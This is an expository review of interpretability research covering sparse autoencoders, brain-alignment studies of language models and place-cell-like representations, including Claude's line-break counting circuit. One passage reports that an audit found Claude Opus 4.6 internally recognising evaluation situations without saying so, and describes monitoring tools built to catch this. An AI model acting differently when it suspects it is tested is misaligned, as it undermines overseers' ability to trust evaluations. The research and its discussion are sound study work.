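Marks is right about the logic of the probing test, and the DeepMind team itself came to doubt whether even an ideal dictionary should have outperformed the alternatives. But that argument can explain any single failure, and by 2025 there were several. The two sides ended up close to agreement. A DeepMind researcher proposed treating sparse autoencoders as another way to cluster data, useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for discovering a model's true directions. Marks said he had already been treating them that way, and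 agreed that anyone who had expected a complete and accurate inventory had good reason to change their mind.

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had gone further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a general shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems.

### Networks with few connections and a return to single units

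Researchers could try to train a network whose units each have one meaning, instead of separating the meanings after training. Bricken and colleagues tried this before 2023 by allowing very few units to be active at once, in the extreme case only one. This ruled out superposition, but the units still had several meanings.

They explained why with a single unit that is either on or off. Four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, occur equally often, and each has its own correct next token. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but can only give the other three tokens equal probability, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token to two equally likely options, for an error of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps.

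Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few inputs and outputs. They then removed everything that a model didn't need for a simple task. To choose between a single and a double mark when closing a quotation in computer code, one model needed only two feed-forward units, which detected quotation marks and told the two kinds apart, and one attention step, which copied the answer to the end. At a given size, sparser models were easier to understand but worse at predicting text. The team also hadn't managed to keep its models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the models that people use have many thousands of times more.

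In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the images for *Curve Detectors*, argued that ordinary networks do not need to be broken down into cleaner units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published with the interpretability company Goodfire and called a working hypothesis, he attributed the hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1 to ordinary design faults and weak tools. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data, and found at least 99 per cent of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. He also withdrew a famous example of superposition that he and Olah had presented in 2019, a car detector whose output seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. On re-examination, no later unit recovered the car from that combination.

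Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90 per cent of units in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture comes from a unit gradually extending its range to related things. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He and his colleagues first glimpsed this in 2021 in the multimodal units in CLIP.

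The large gap between 90 per cent and Bricken's median score of 0 is hard to interpret because the two measurements differ in several ways. Bricken's model had a single layer and far fewer units than modern models, which also have a different design. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on the threshold for weak responses. The threshold matters a lot here because Bricken's ratings covered weak responses too.

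Goodfire has other evidence that weak responses can often be ignored. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations from one kind of language model increased its error by only 2.9 per cent, according to a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The post's author praises the work but points out that interpretability was supposed to reveal how models might behave in situations nobody had anticipated. We can learn little about such situations from a small average increase in error. An activation that hardly matters on ordinary text could matter a great deal on a rare and dangerous request, much as the bed unit mattered for youth hostels.

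If Cammarata is right, superposition correctly described toy networks, but researchers applied it too readily to real ones. A fair test would compare neurons and dictionary features in the same modern model, across their full range of responses. It would also check whether silencing them has the effects expected from their labels.

### Where the method stands

Anthropic, which had done most to popularise sparse autoencoders, changed course too. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their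 output reveals less. Another was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce.

Translating activations into text had proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This is still an autoencoder, but it encodes the activation as prose instead of a short list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The team checked these cases with independent methods. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough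 to be a main defence.

Sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploring a model and finding hypotheses to test, but the claim that they would provide the correct list of a network's parts has not held up.

### What came from the brain and what came from signal processing

In its summary of the 2023 work *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic credits earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and each field's contribution can be roughly identified.

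The sparsity penalty was also developed outside neuroscience. In the same year as Olshausen and Field's paper, the statistician Robert Tibshirani published the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute values to pick out the few variables that matter in a prediction. Engineers were developing similar methods to describe sounds and images with few components. From about 2004, researchers in compressed sensing established when a long list of mostly zero values can be recovered from far fewer measurements. Elhage and colleagues relied on this theory, which does not involve biological neurons, to argue that superposition was plausible.

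Olshausen and Field's main contribution was to learn the patterns from the data, at a time when engineers mostly chose theirs from standard sets of mathematical functions. Later work on dictionary learning, from which the sparse autoencoder descends, built on their example. Their hypothesis that natural scenes have sparse causes also carried over to language, where most possible subjects are absent from any given sentence. Research on the visual cortex therefore contributed a method and a hypothesis about the world, and that influence would be real even if the cortex turned out to do something else.

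The neuroscience idea of sparse coding was much less useful for predicting what language models contain. In Olshausen and Field's theory, the brain's cells form the sparse code. Under the superposition hypothesis, a language model's features are directions spread over many units, and sparsely active units appear only in the autoencoder, where a penalty forces most units to stay inactive. Because the method produces this sparseness, it isn't evidence that language models resemble the cortex. If most units in modern models turn out to have one main job each, those models would be closer to what Olshausen and Field described than anything researchers found with the autoencoder, which grew out of their work.

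## Predictive coding and the match between language models and the brain, 2021 to 2026

Some researchers compare a language model's activations with brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text. Since 2021, several teams have taken a close match as a sign that the model and the brain both work by prediction. Most of these teams were arguing about the brain, but if the match came from a shared computation, a correct theory of how the brain handles language would partly describe the model too.

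### How researchers calculate a brain score

In one much-used experiment, nine people read 384 sentences in a scanner, which measured blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. To compare a language model with these recordings, researchers give it the same sentences and record the activations of one layer. For each voxel, they then fit a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + …

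Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. The researchers choose the weights using most of the sentences and test them on the rest. They need the separate test because a layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 activations per token. With more weights than sentences, the sum could fit the training sentences almost perfectly whatever the language model had learned.

brain score = correlation between predicted and measured responses / ceiling

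The ceiling estimates how well any model could do, given the noise in the recordings. If the correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the score is 75 per cent. Even a perfect score here would mean a correlation of only 0.32, which explains about 10 per cent of the variation in the recordings.

A high score means the activations contain information that also affects the brain's response. As with a probe, the researchers fit the weights of the mapping, so the score doesn't show how the network computed that information or whether the network uses it.

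### Three results in favour of prediction

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. People read short passages in a scanner, read single sentences with electrodes in place, or listened to five-minute stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL scored close to 100 per cent on the first two sets and 32 per cent on the stories.

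Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) found a similar link in recordings from 102 people.

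Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked directly for the brain's predictions of upcoming words. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The team represented each word by a static vector, a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and used it to predict brain activity at different moments before and after the word. They could predict this activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

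When GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly, brain activity matched the guess before the word was spoken and the actual word afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word and then calculate how surprising the real one is. For GPT-2, though, the researchers calculated the surprise themselves from its output.

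Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used scans of 304 people listening to stories to test for predictions further ahead. They combined GPT-2's activations for the current word with its activations for seven later words. The best window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds of speech, and raised the average brain score by 23 per cent. Frontal areas matched more distant words than temporal areas did.

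The team then trained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and its own middle-layer activations eight words ahead. Brain scores in several frontal and parietal areas rose by a little over 2 per cent on average. Caucheteux and colleagues interpreted their results as support for hierarchical predictive coding in the brain, but they thought ordinary language models lacked such a hierarchy. So even on their interpretation, GPT-2 does not do the kind of predictive coding the theory describes.

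### The rival account

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed a different reason for the match. Predicting the next word requires information about grammar, topic, word meaning and more, which is also useful for many other tasks. The brain presumably represents much of this information too, so a language model could match the brain well even if the brain did not learn by prediction.

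They collected 97 representations of language, mostly layers of models trained for prediction, translation or labelling parts of speech. They tested how well each one predicted brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. This brain fit had a correlation of 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word, 0.864 with how well it could reproduce the other 96 representations, and 0.780 with how well it could reproduce a layer from an English-to-German translation model. The last correlation does not show that the listeners' brains were translating into German, which none of them spoke fluently.

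This also weakens Schrimpf and colleagues' argument that prediction is special because accuracy on other tasks didn't correlate with brain scores. They used accuracy on a particular collection of tests, while Antonello and Huth measured how widely useful a representation was.

To separate the two accounts, they needed a case where the best representation for predicting words was not the most generally useful one. GPT-2 provided one, because its last layer is the best at predicting the next word but layers nearer the middle are better at reproducing other representations. The fit to brain activity peaked between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the network and then fell sharply.

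The last layer might still have matched predictions in one small part of the brain, so Antonello and Huth fitted three encoding models to every voxel. One used the ninth of the 12 layers, another used the last, and the third used both. If the last layer contained extra information about a voxel, the third model should explain more of that voxel's activity than the ninth layer alone. Adding the last layer brought no significant gain anywhere in the cortex, while the ninth explained some activity that the last could not.

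This is good evidence against the simplest predictive account, in which a model matches the brain because both represent the next word. It doesn't rule out prediction in the brain, because scanners may be too slow to detect word-by-word predictions, and the brain may predict meanings instead of particular words. Antonello and Huth accept both possibilities but think supporters of the second need to specify what result would count against it.

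The pattern across layers seems to hold outside English. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models matched the brain in all three languages, but a measure of how surprising each word was did not reproduce the rise and fall of brain scores across layers. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* found that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the timing of responses in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, which seems to favour a shared sequence of processing. But any system that starts with single words and gradually adds context might show such an order, whether or not it computes prediction errors.

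In a rare experiment that changed the models themselves, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to match brain activity badly while still predicting text well. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning. The paper concludes that language models need brain alignment for strong linguistic performance. But Antonello and Huth's account predicts the same decline, because training a model to match the brain badly would remove some of the linguistic information that the model and the brain share.

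### Words that seem to appear before anyone hears them

The strongest evidence for the predictive reading was Goldstein's finding that brain activity matches a word before it is spoken. But this match could also arise because neighbouring words are related. Someone who hears "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock", and a regression can learn the same association. The vector for "Holmes" may then predict activity from half a second earlier because the brain was still responding to "Sherlock".

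In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the brain with systems that can't predict. They first reproduced Goldstein's result using magnetic recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Brain activity before a word matched that word, and the match was better for predictable words.

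The team then ran the same analysis with static word vectors in place of brain activity, and again with the sound of the recording. Both signs of prediction appeared each time, including with the podcast that Goldstein's patients had heard, even though a sound recording doesn't predict its next word.

Goldstein and colleagues had already tried to remove the effect of neighbouring words, for example by leaving out word pairs that occurred more than once. Schönmann and colleagues tried this and a stricter correction, subtracting from each word's vector everything the previous word's vector could predict. The corrected vectors still predicted the earlier sound. As long as a vector identifies a word, a regression can learn what usually comes before that word.

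A second set of recordings used computer-generated speech, whose sound did not match predictable words better than unpredictable ones. The brain recordings showed no reliable advantage for predictable words either. This set contained much less data per person, so noise could also explain the missing effect.

Goldstein's result for GPT-2's wrong guesses may have a similar explanation. Those guesses depend on the preceding words, so brain activity that reflects only the preceding words could still match the guess. Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict language, but they suggest that a brain signal is convincing evidence of prediction only if it exceeds what the same analysis finds in the text or sound alone, and the signal in their data did not.

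Azizpour and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different test in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. The early match remained after they controlled for correlations in the text. But if the brain had activated a word in advance, the pattern before the word should have resembled the pattern after it, and they found no stable overlap. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann's study, Antonello (2026) called for experiments that test causes, because encoding models show only correlations.

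### Sentence length and position

The debate so far depends on the assumption that brain scores measure something about language. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues questioned this assumption in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) by reanalysing the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf had used.

They first examined how earlier studies had split the data. Those studies had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, which often put the second sentence of a passage in the test set and the first and third in the training set. Because blood flow changes slowly, scans of neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so a model could score well just by identifying which sentences came from the same passage.

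To find out how much this helped, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no words but gave each passage its own pattern and made neighbouring sentences similar. With the random division, these features scored higher than GPT2-XL. When the team kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, with the middle layers matching best instead of the first and last. Antonello and Huth had tested on separate stories, so this error does not explain their result.

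The team then used the corrected division to examine untrained models. In Schrimpf's study, GPT2-XL with random weights had averaged about 51 per cent across the three sets, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture was itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that, for the passages, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98 to 100 per cent of the untrained model's fit.

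An untrained model's activations reflect a sentence's position and length for simple reasons. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, and even random position vectors give sentences in the same place similar activations. Its first feed-forward layer also tends to add a small positive amount to each token's activations. The team summed these activations across each sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals.

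For the trained model, they added further features one kind at a time and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's fit these could explain in the two passage experiments:

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

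Training therefore added information, but most of it was about which words were present, regardless of context. In the electrode recordings, the position of each word in its sentence explained about 82 per cent of the trained model's fit. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

These datasets were small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that context might matter more with many hours of recordings per person. In Goldstein's podcast data, GPT-2's context-dependent vectors matched brain activity at 71 electrodes where static vectors did not.

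Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues later extended the work to more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). Simple signals, such as position and the rate at which words arrived, again fully explained the scores of untrained models and scored nearly as well as trained ones. The researchers added that many studies avoid these errors. *Open reviews* (2025), on the website of Goldstein's co-author Samuel Nastase, accepts the criticism of random divisions but applies it to "a particular thread of papers". The objection undermines Schrimpf's near-perfect scores more than the general finding that language models match brain activity.

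### A language network inside language models

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025, first released in 2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues borrowed a different method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by finding the voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". The team applied the same contrast to 18 language models.

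Each model received 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For every unit, the team calculated how far apart the two average activations were, relative to how much they varied:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A unit that averages 0.6 for sentences and 0.2 for non-words, with both standard deviations equal to 1, has a t of about 4.4. The units with the highest t became the model's language network. One version of Llama 3 has 32 layers of 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1 per cent contains about 1,300 units.

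The team then silenced these units in ten models. Silencing the top 0.125 per cent clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while silencing the same number of random units had very little effect. With 1 per cent silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" over and over, but it still finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were silenced.

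The units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. Their response was strongest to sentences, weakest to non-words, and in between for scrambled real words and for grammatical sentences made of nonsense words. They responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. The selection procedure picked units that responded more to sentences than to non-words, but it didn't determine how they would respond to the other kinds of text.

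These results are stronger evidence about what happens inside the models than a brain score is, because silencing the units changed what the models could do. They don't yet show that the models have a separate system for language. People with damage to their language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic, but a model without its language units can't understand any task given in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. Arithmetic written only in symbols might be a fairer test.

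Another problem is that the team chose units from the residual stream, whose individual coordinates are arbitrary, so an equivalent model could give a different set. Non-words are also harder to predict than sentences and contain unusual letter combinations, so some of the chosen units may respond to familiar text in general.

The method worked less well for other abilities. The team looked for units involved in demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For units involved in understanding other people's beliefs, it compared stories about someone with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph or map. Only three of ten models did worse on hard mathematics problems when the team silenced the reasoning units than when it silenced random units. Four showed the expected damage on questions about beliefs. The team used one benchmark for each ability and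 tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so larger models might give clearer results.

Later work has narrowed down what the match with human language areas involves. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) found that formal aspects of language, such as grammar, describe the human language network better than functional aspects, such as using language to reason. Researchers have also looked for finer divisions within language models. Syntactic agreement, for example, takes several forms. "Dogs" goes with "these" rather than "this", and with "bark" rather than "barks". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the different types rely on shared units, which suggests that the models have some general machinery for agreement.

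## Place cells in networks that do not navigate, 2022 to 2026

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, applied neuroscientists' tests for navigation-related cells to image classifiers, which do not need to navigate. They found units resembling place cells, border cells (which fire near a wall) and head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a particular way). Networks with random weights also contained such units.

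### Spatial units in image classifiers

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory with a square area for a simulated animal to explore. The animal could stand at 289 points and looked in 24 directions at each, which gave 6,936 views. The team fed these to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each in a trained and an untrained version, and judged the units by criteria from earlier work:

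- A place unit has at least one field that covers between 10 pixels and half of the area.
- A head-direction unit responds unevenly across directions. The team drew an arrow for each direction, as long as the unit's average response, and averaged the arrows. They cancel out if the unit responds equally in every direction.
- A border unit is more active near one of the walls than in the centre, by a score above 0.5.

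Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in both early and late layers, and most combined more than one kind of tuning. Such tuning can arise even in a random filter, because views from neighbouring points look alike. For example, a unit that responds to a doorway will be most active where the doorway fills much of the view, which gives it a place field, and when the animal faces the doorway, which gives it a preferred direction.

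The team then trained a linear readout on the views from 30 per cent of the points and tested it on the rest. In every network, trained or not, the readout estimated the animal's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall much better than chance. When the team removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and trained a new readout on the others, accuracy barely changed. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units that the readout had relied on most reduced accuracy more, but the remaining units still carried usable information about position.

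Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cells may be inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and superfluous to spatial cognition. Their experiment supports the claim that the cells are inevitable better than the claim that they are superfluous. Training a new readout after each removal shows that the information is also available in other units. It can't show that a system that uses position would manage without the tuned units, because these classifiers don't use position.

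One of the three reviewers whose reports the journal *eLife* published with the paper made much the same objection. The reviewer argued that showing the units had no special role would require silencing the tuned units in a network that navigates. The reviewer also thought the criteria for identifying the units were looser than those used for real cells. Only a small minority of the place units had no preferred direction, unlike in the hippocampus, and some of the border units seemed to respond to the view of a wall from a particular angle.

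Reviewers also pointed to experiments that are hard to explain by vision alone. Spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark. When a prominent landmark moves, head-direction cells shift their preferred directions together, including cells whose preferred direction points away from the landmark. Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which the study had left out.

Luo and colleagues said in their response that they meant the classifiers as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They said anyone announcing a new cell type should have to rule it out, and they planned further tests with blurred images and different rooms. A null hypothesis is a good use of the result, but a more modest one than the title suggests. As one reviewer noted, someone must still show that the recorded cells do no better than the null hypothesis predicts.

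Like spatial units, units that resemble other well-known brain cells can appear without training. In 2021 Se-Bum Paik and colleagues reported units tuned to number, and others selective for faces, in image networks with random weights.

### A transformer and a model of the hippocampus

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) connected transformers with the hippocampus through their equations rather than through resemblance between tuning curves.

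They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), an existing model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. TEM moves around a simulated world and predicts what it will sense next. Suppose it sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, and south to a pig. If it has learned how space works, it can predict that going west will lead back to the cat, even though it has never gone west from the pig.

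One part of TEM keeps a location code, g, and updates it with each movement, which is path integration. The other part is a memory. At every step it pairs g with the current observation, x, and stores the pairing. These pairings are the model's hippocampal cells. To predict, TEM works out its next location and uses that as a cue to retrieve what it sensed there before. In a single step of retrieval, each memory counts in proportion to how well its location matches the cue:

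recalled x = α × [(g · g₁) x₁ + (g · g₂) x₂ + …]

Here g₁ and x₁ are the location code and observation from the first memory, and α is a constant.

Attention in a transformer does something very similar. Each position computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current query with the keys at earlier positions and returns a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. If the location codes serve as queries and keys and the observations serve as values, the main difference is that attention passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. With matches of 4, 1 and 0, TEM would weight three memories in that ratio, so the best match would contribute 80 per cent of the total, compared with about 94 per cent under softmax.

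The derivation simplifies TEM. It covers one step of retrieval, which TEM repeats, and omits the function that TEM applies to the result. It also treats two further weightings as constant, on the grounds that TEM would otherwise favour some memories over others.

Whittington and colleagues had to change the transformer as well. They computed queries and keys from position alone and values from observations alone, and gave the network access only to earlier steps. They replaced the usual fixed position codes with ones that the network learned to update after each movement. When they trained this version on the navigation task, its position codes developed patterns resembling grid cells and band cells. It also learned from far fewer examples than TEM, although they had not optimised the TEM code and warned that the comparison wasn't fair.

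They stressed that they linked transformers with the hippocampus because of the equations, not because the learned patterns looked similar. The link doesn't extend easily to language models. These also attend only to earlier tokens, but they normally compute queries, keys and values from the whole residual stream, and they receive no movement signals. The result therefore gives no particular reason to expect place cells in a language model.

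### How Claude decides where to break a line

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers reported something like place cells in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. Unlike a person, the model cannot see when a line is nearly full, because it receives only a series of tokens with no character counts. Yet it predicted the line breaks reliably by the third line of a text.

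In the main example, each line can hold 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space before it. Only eight remain, so the correct prediction is a line break.

The team started with a dictionary of 10 million features, extracted with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of them tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a limited range, for instance from about 35 to 55 characters, which overlapped with the ranges of its neighbours. Ranges further along the line were wider. The team compared these features to place cells in an animal on a straight track, and the widening to how brains represent number.

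Attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, produce the count. Several in the first layer estimate it from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, but readouts trained to recover the count at this stage were still typically off by about five characters.

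The team averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. The ten features mark points along this curve, and a mixture of two or three neighbouring features closely approximates the points between them.

A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. On a straight line, the counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need an enormous range of values, and giving each its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The team simulated points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. So the shape follows from packing an ordered quantity into a small space, whether or not the quantity is related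 to place.

**Comparing the count with the line width.** The tokens for line breaks carry information about the width of the line that has just ended, also arranged along a curve. Certain heads, which the team called boundary heads, compare the two curves. Imagine that both are circles on which each character is a turn of 3 degrees. A head that rotates the count by a fixed offset then produces a match of

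match = cos(3° × (count + offset − width))

With an offset of 8 and a width of 50, the match is 1 at a count of 42 but only 0.41 at 20. The head therefore reads most strongly from the earlier line break when about eight characters remain, and the same rotation works for other widths. If the counts lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply count by width, and the product would not peak near the boundary.

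The model's actual weights align the directions for count and width almost perfectly. In the residual stream, these directions had a similarity of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head transformed them, the best-matching pairs had a similarity close to 1, while a random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but the model combines several heads with different offsets, and their sum separates the cases. Their output activates features that respond at particular distances from the end of the line. The team compared these features to boundary cells, also called border cells.

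Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at distinguishing places that needed a line break from those that didn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Changing the count and fooling the model

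Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing Claude's activations. Removing the six count dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on Claude's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. They also left the "aluminum" text unchanged but replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether Claude broke the line. Changing the representation of characters remaining did the same. These effects are much more specific than a general loss of performance.

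The team found the misleading text by examining what else the counting heads do. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. In files that record changes to code, this string marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the team inserted it into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, Claude no longer predicted the line break properly.

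They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. With most of them, Claude's top prediction was still a line break. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators, and strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The team compared this to visual illusions in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks, but did not claim that the mechanisms were the same.

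### What the comparison with the brain contributed

The paper gives an unusually frank account of how the team made its discoveries. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made almost no progress. They hadn't realised that they needed to treat line width and character count separately, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the dictionary features. They then used an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on a given text, to see how the model combines the quantities and to find a boundary head.

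Place cells and boundary cells appear in this account only as parallels. The team singles out one successful prediction, that there must be more boundary heads after the first. That prediction came from the geometry, because a single head can't produce enough curvature in its output. The comparison gave two sets of features familiar names, but I can't find any step in the mechanism that it helped uncover. The paper identifies no counterpart in the brain for the most surprising part, the rotation of one curve against another.

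The likeness to place cells also depends partly on the method. Place cells are single cells, but the count features come from a sparse dictionary, and the procedure that builds such a dictionary may well divide a smooth curve into overlapping stretches. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges with dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the division isn't arbitrary, but they also describe the curve and the features as two views of the same thing. The boundary heads are stronger evidence for the likeness, because they are components of the model itself and different heads also respond most strongly at different distances.

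### Line breaking in open models

Outside researchers could check the result in open models, because anyone can download their weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. They measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and how much of the variation in character count a linear probe could recover (R²).

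| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² | Layer with best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (base model) | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size can't fully explain the results. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data explains the gap. In the more capable models, the average activations followed a smooth curve, mostly within three dimensions. Features in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 peaked at different points along the line, as they had in Claude. The count was easiest to recover in somewhat later layers than in Claude, where it was already clear in the first layers. These measurements confirm that the models represent the count, but they don't show that the models use it.

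Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, provided that evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contained most of the curve sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, whereas removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small set of additional weights to pull the activations towards an ideal helix, without showing the model where the line breaks belonged. This reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct answers.

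When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the counting error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the benefit must have come from other changes that the training caused. The model needs the helix, but the helix's imperfections don't account for most of the model's errors.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines and found that the counting curve appeared at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the count dimensions early in training had no effect, but removing them did more damage as the curve formed. This is expected if the task produces the curve, and it distinguishes the curve from the spatial units in untrained classifiers.

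A similar mechanism handles other kinds of length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words and found three heads that together signalled how close the end was. The same heads were also involved when a prompt contained several random strings of equal length. The model stored the length at the mark that closed each string. When the team replaced the activations at those marks with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model ended its next string at roughly the shorter length. The curves for position and target length lined up much as they had in Claude. Two of the three authors had also worked on the Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but anyone can repeat the experiment because the model is open.

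The resemblance to place cells is weaker for other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table position and number size. They reported a nearly one-dimensional curve for bracket depth and table columns, and features resembling place cells for bracket depth. Indentation took up two or three dimensions, and number size formed no orderly curve. Removing the main dimensions made each quantity much harder to decode, but they did not test whether it changed what the models wrote.

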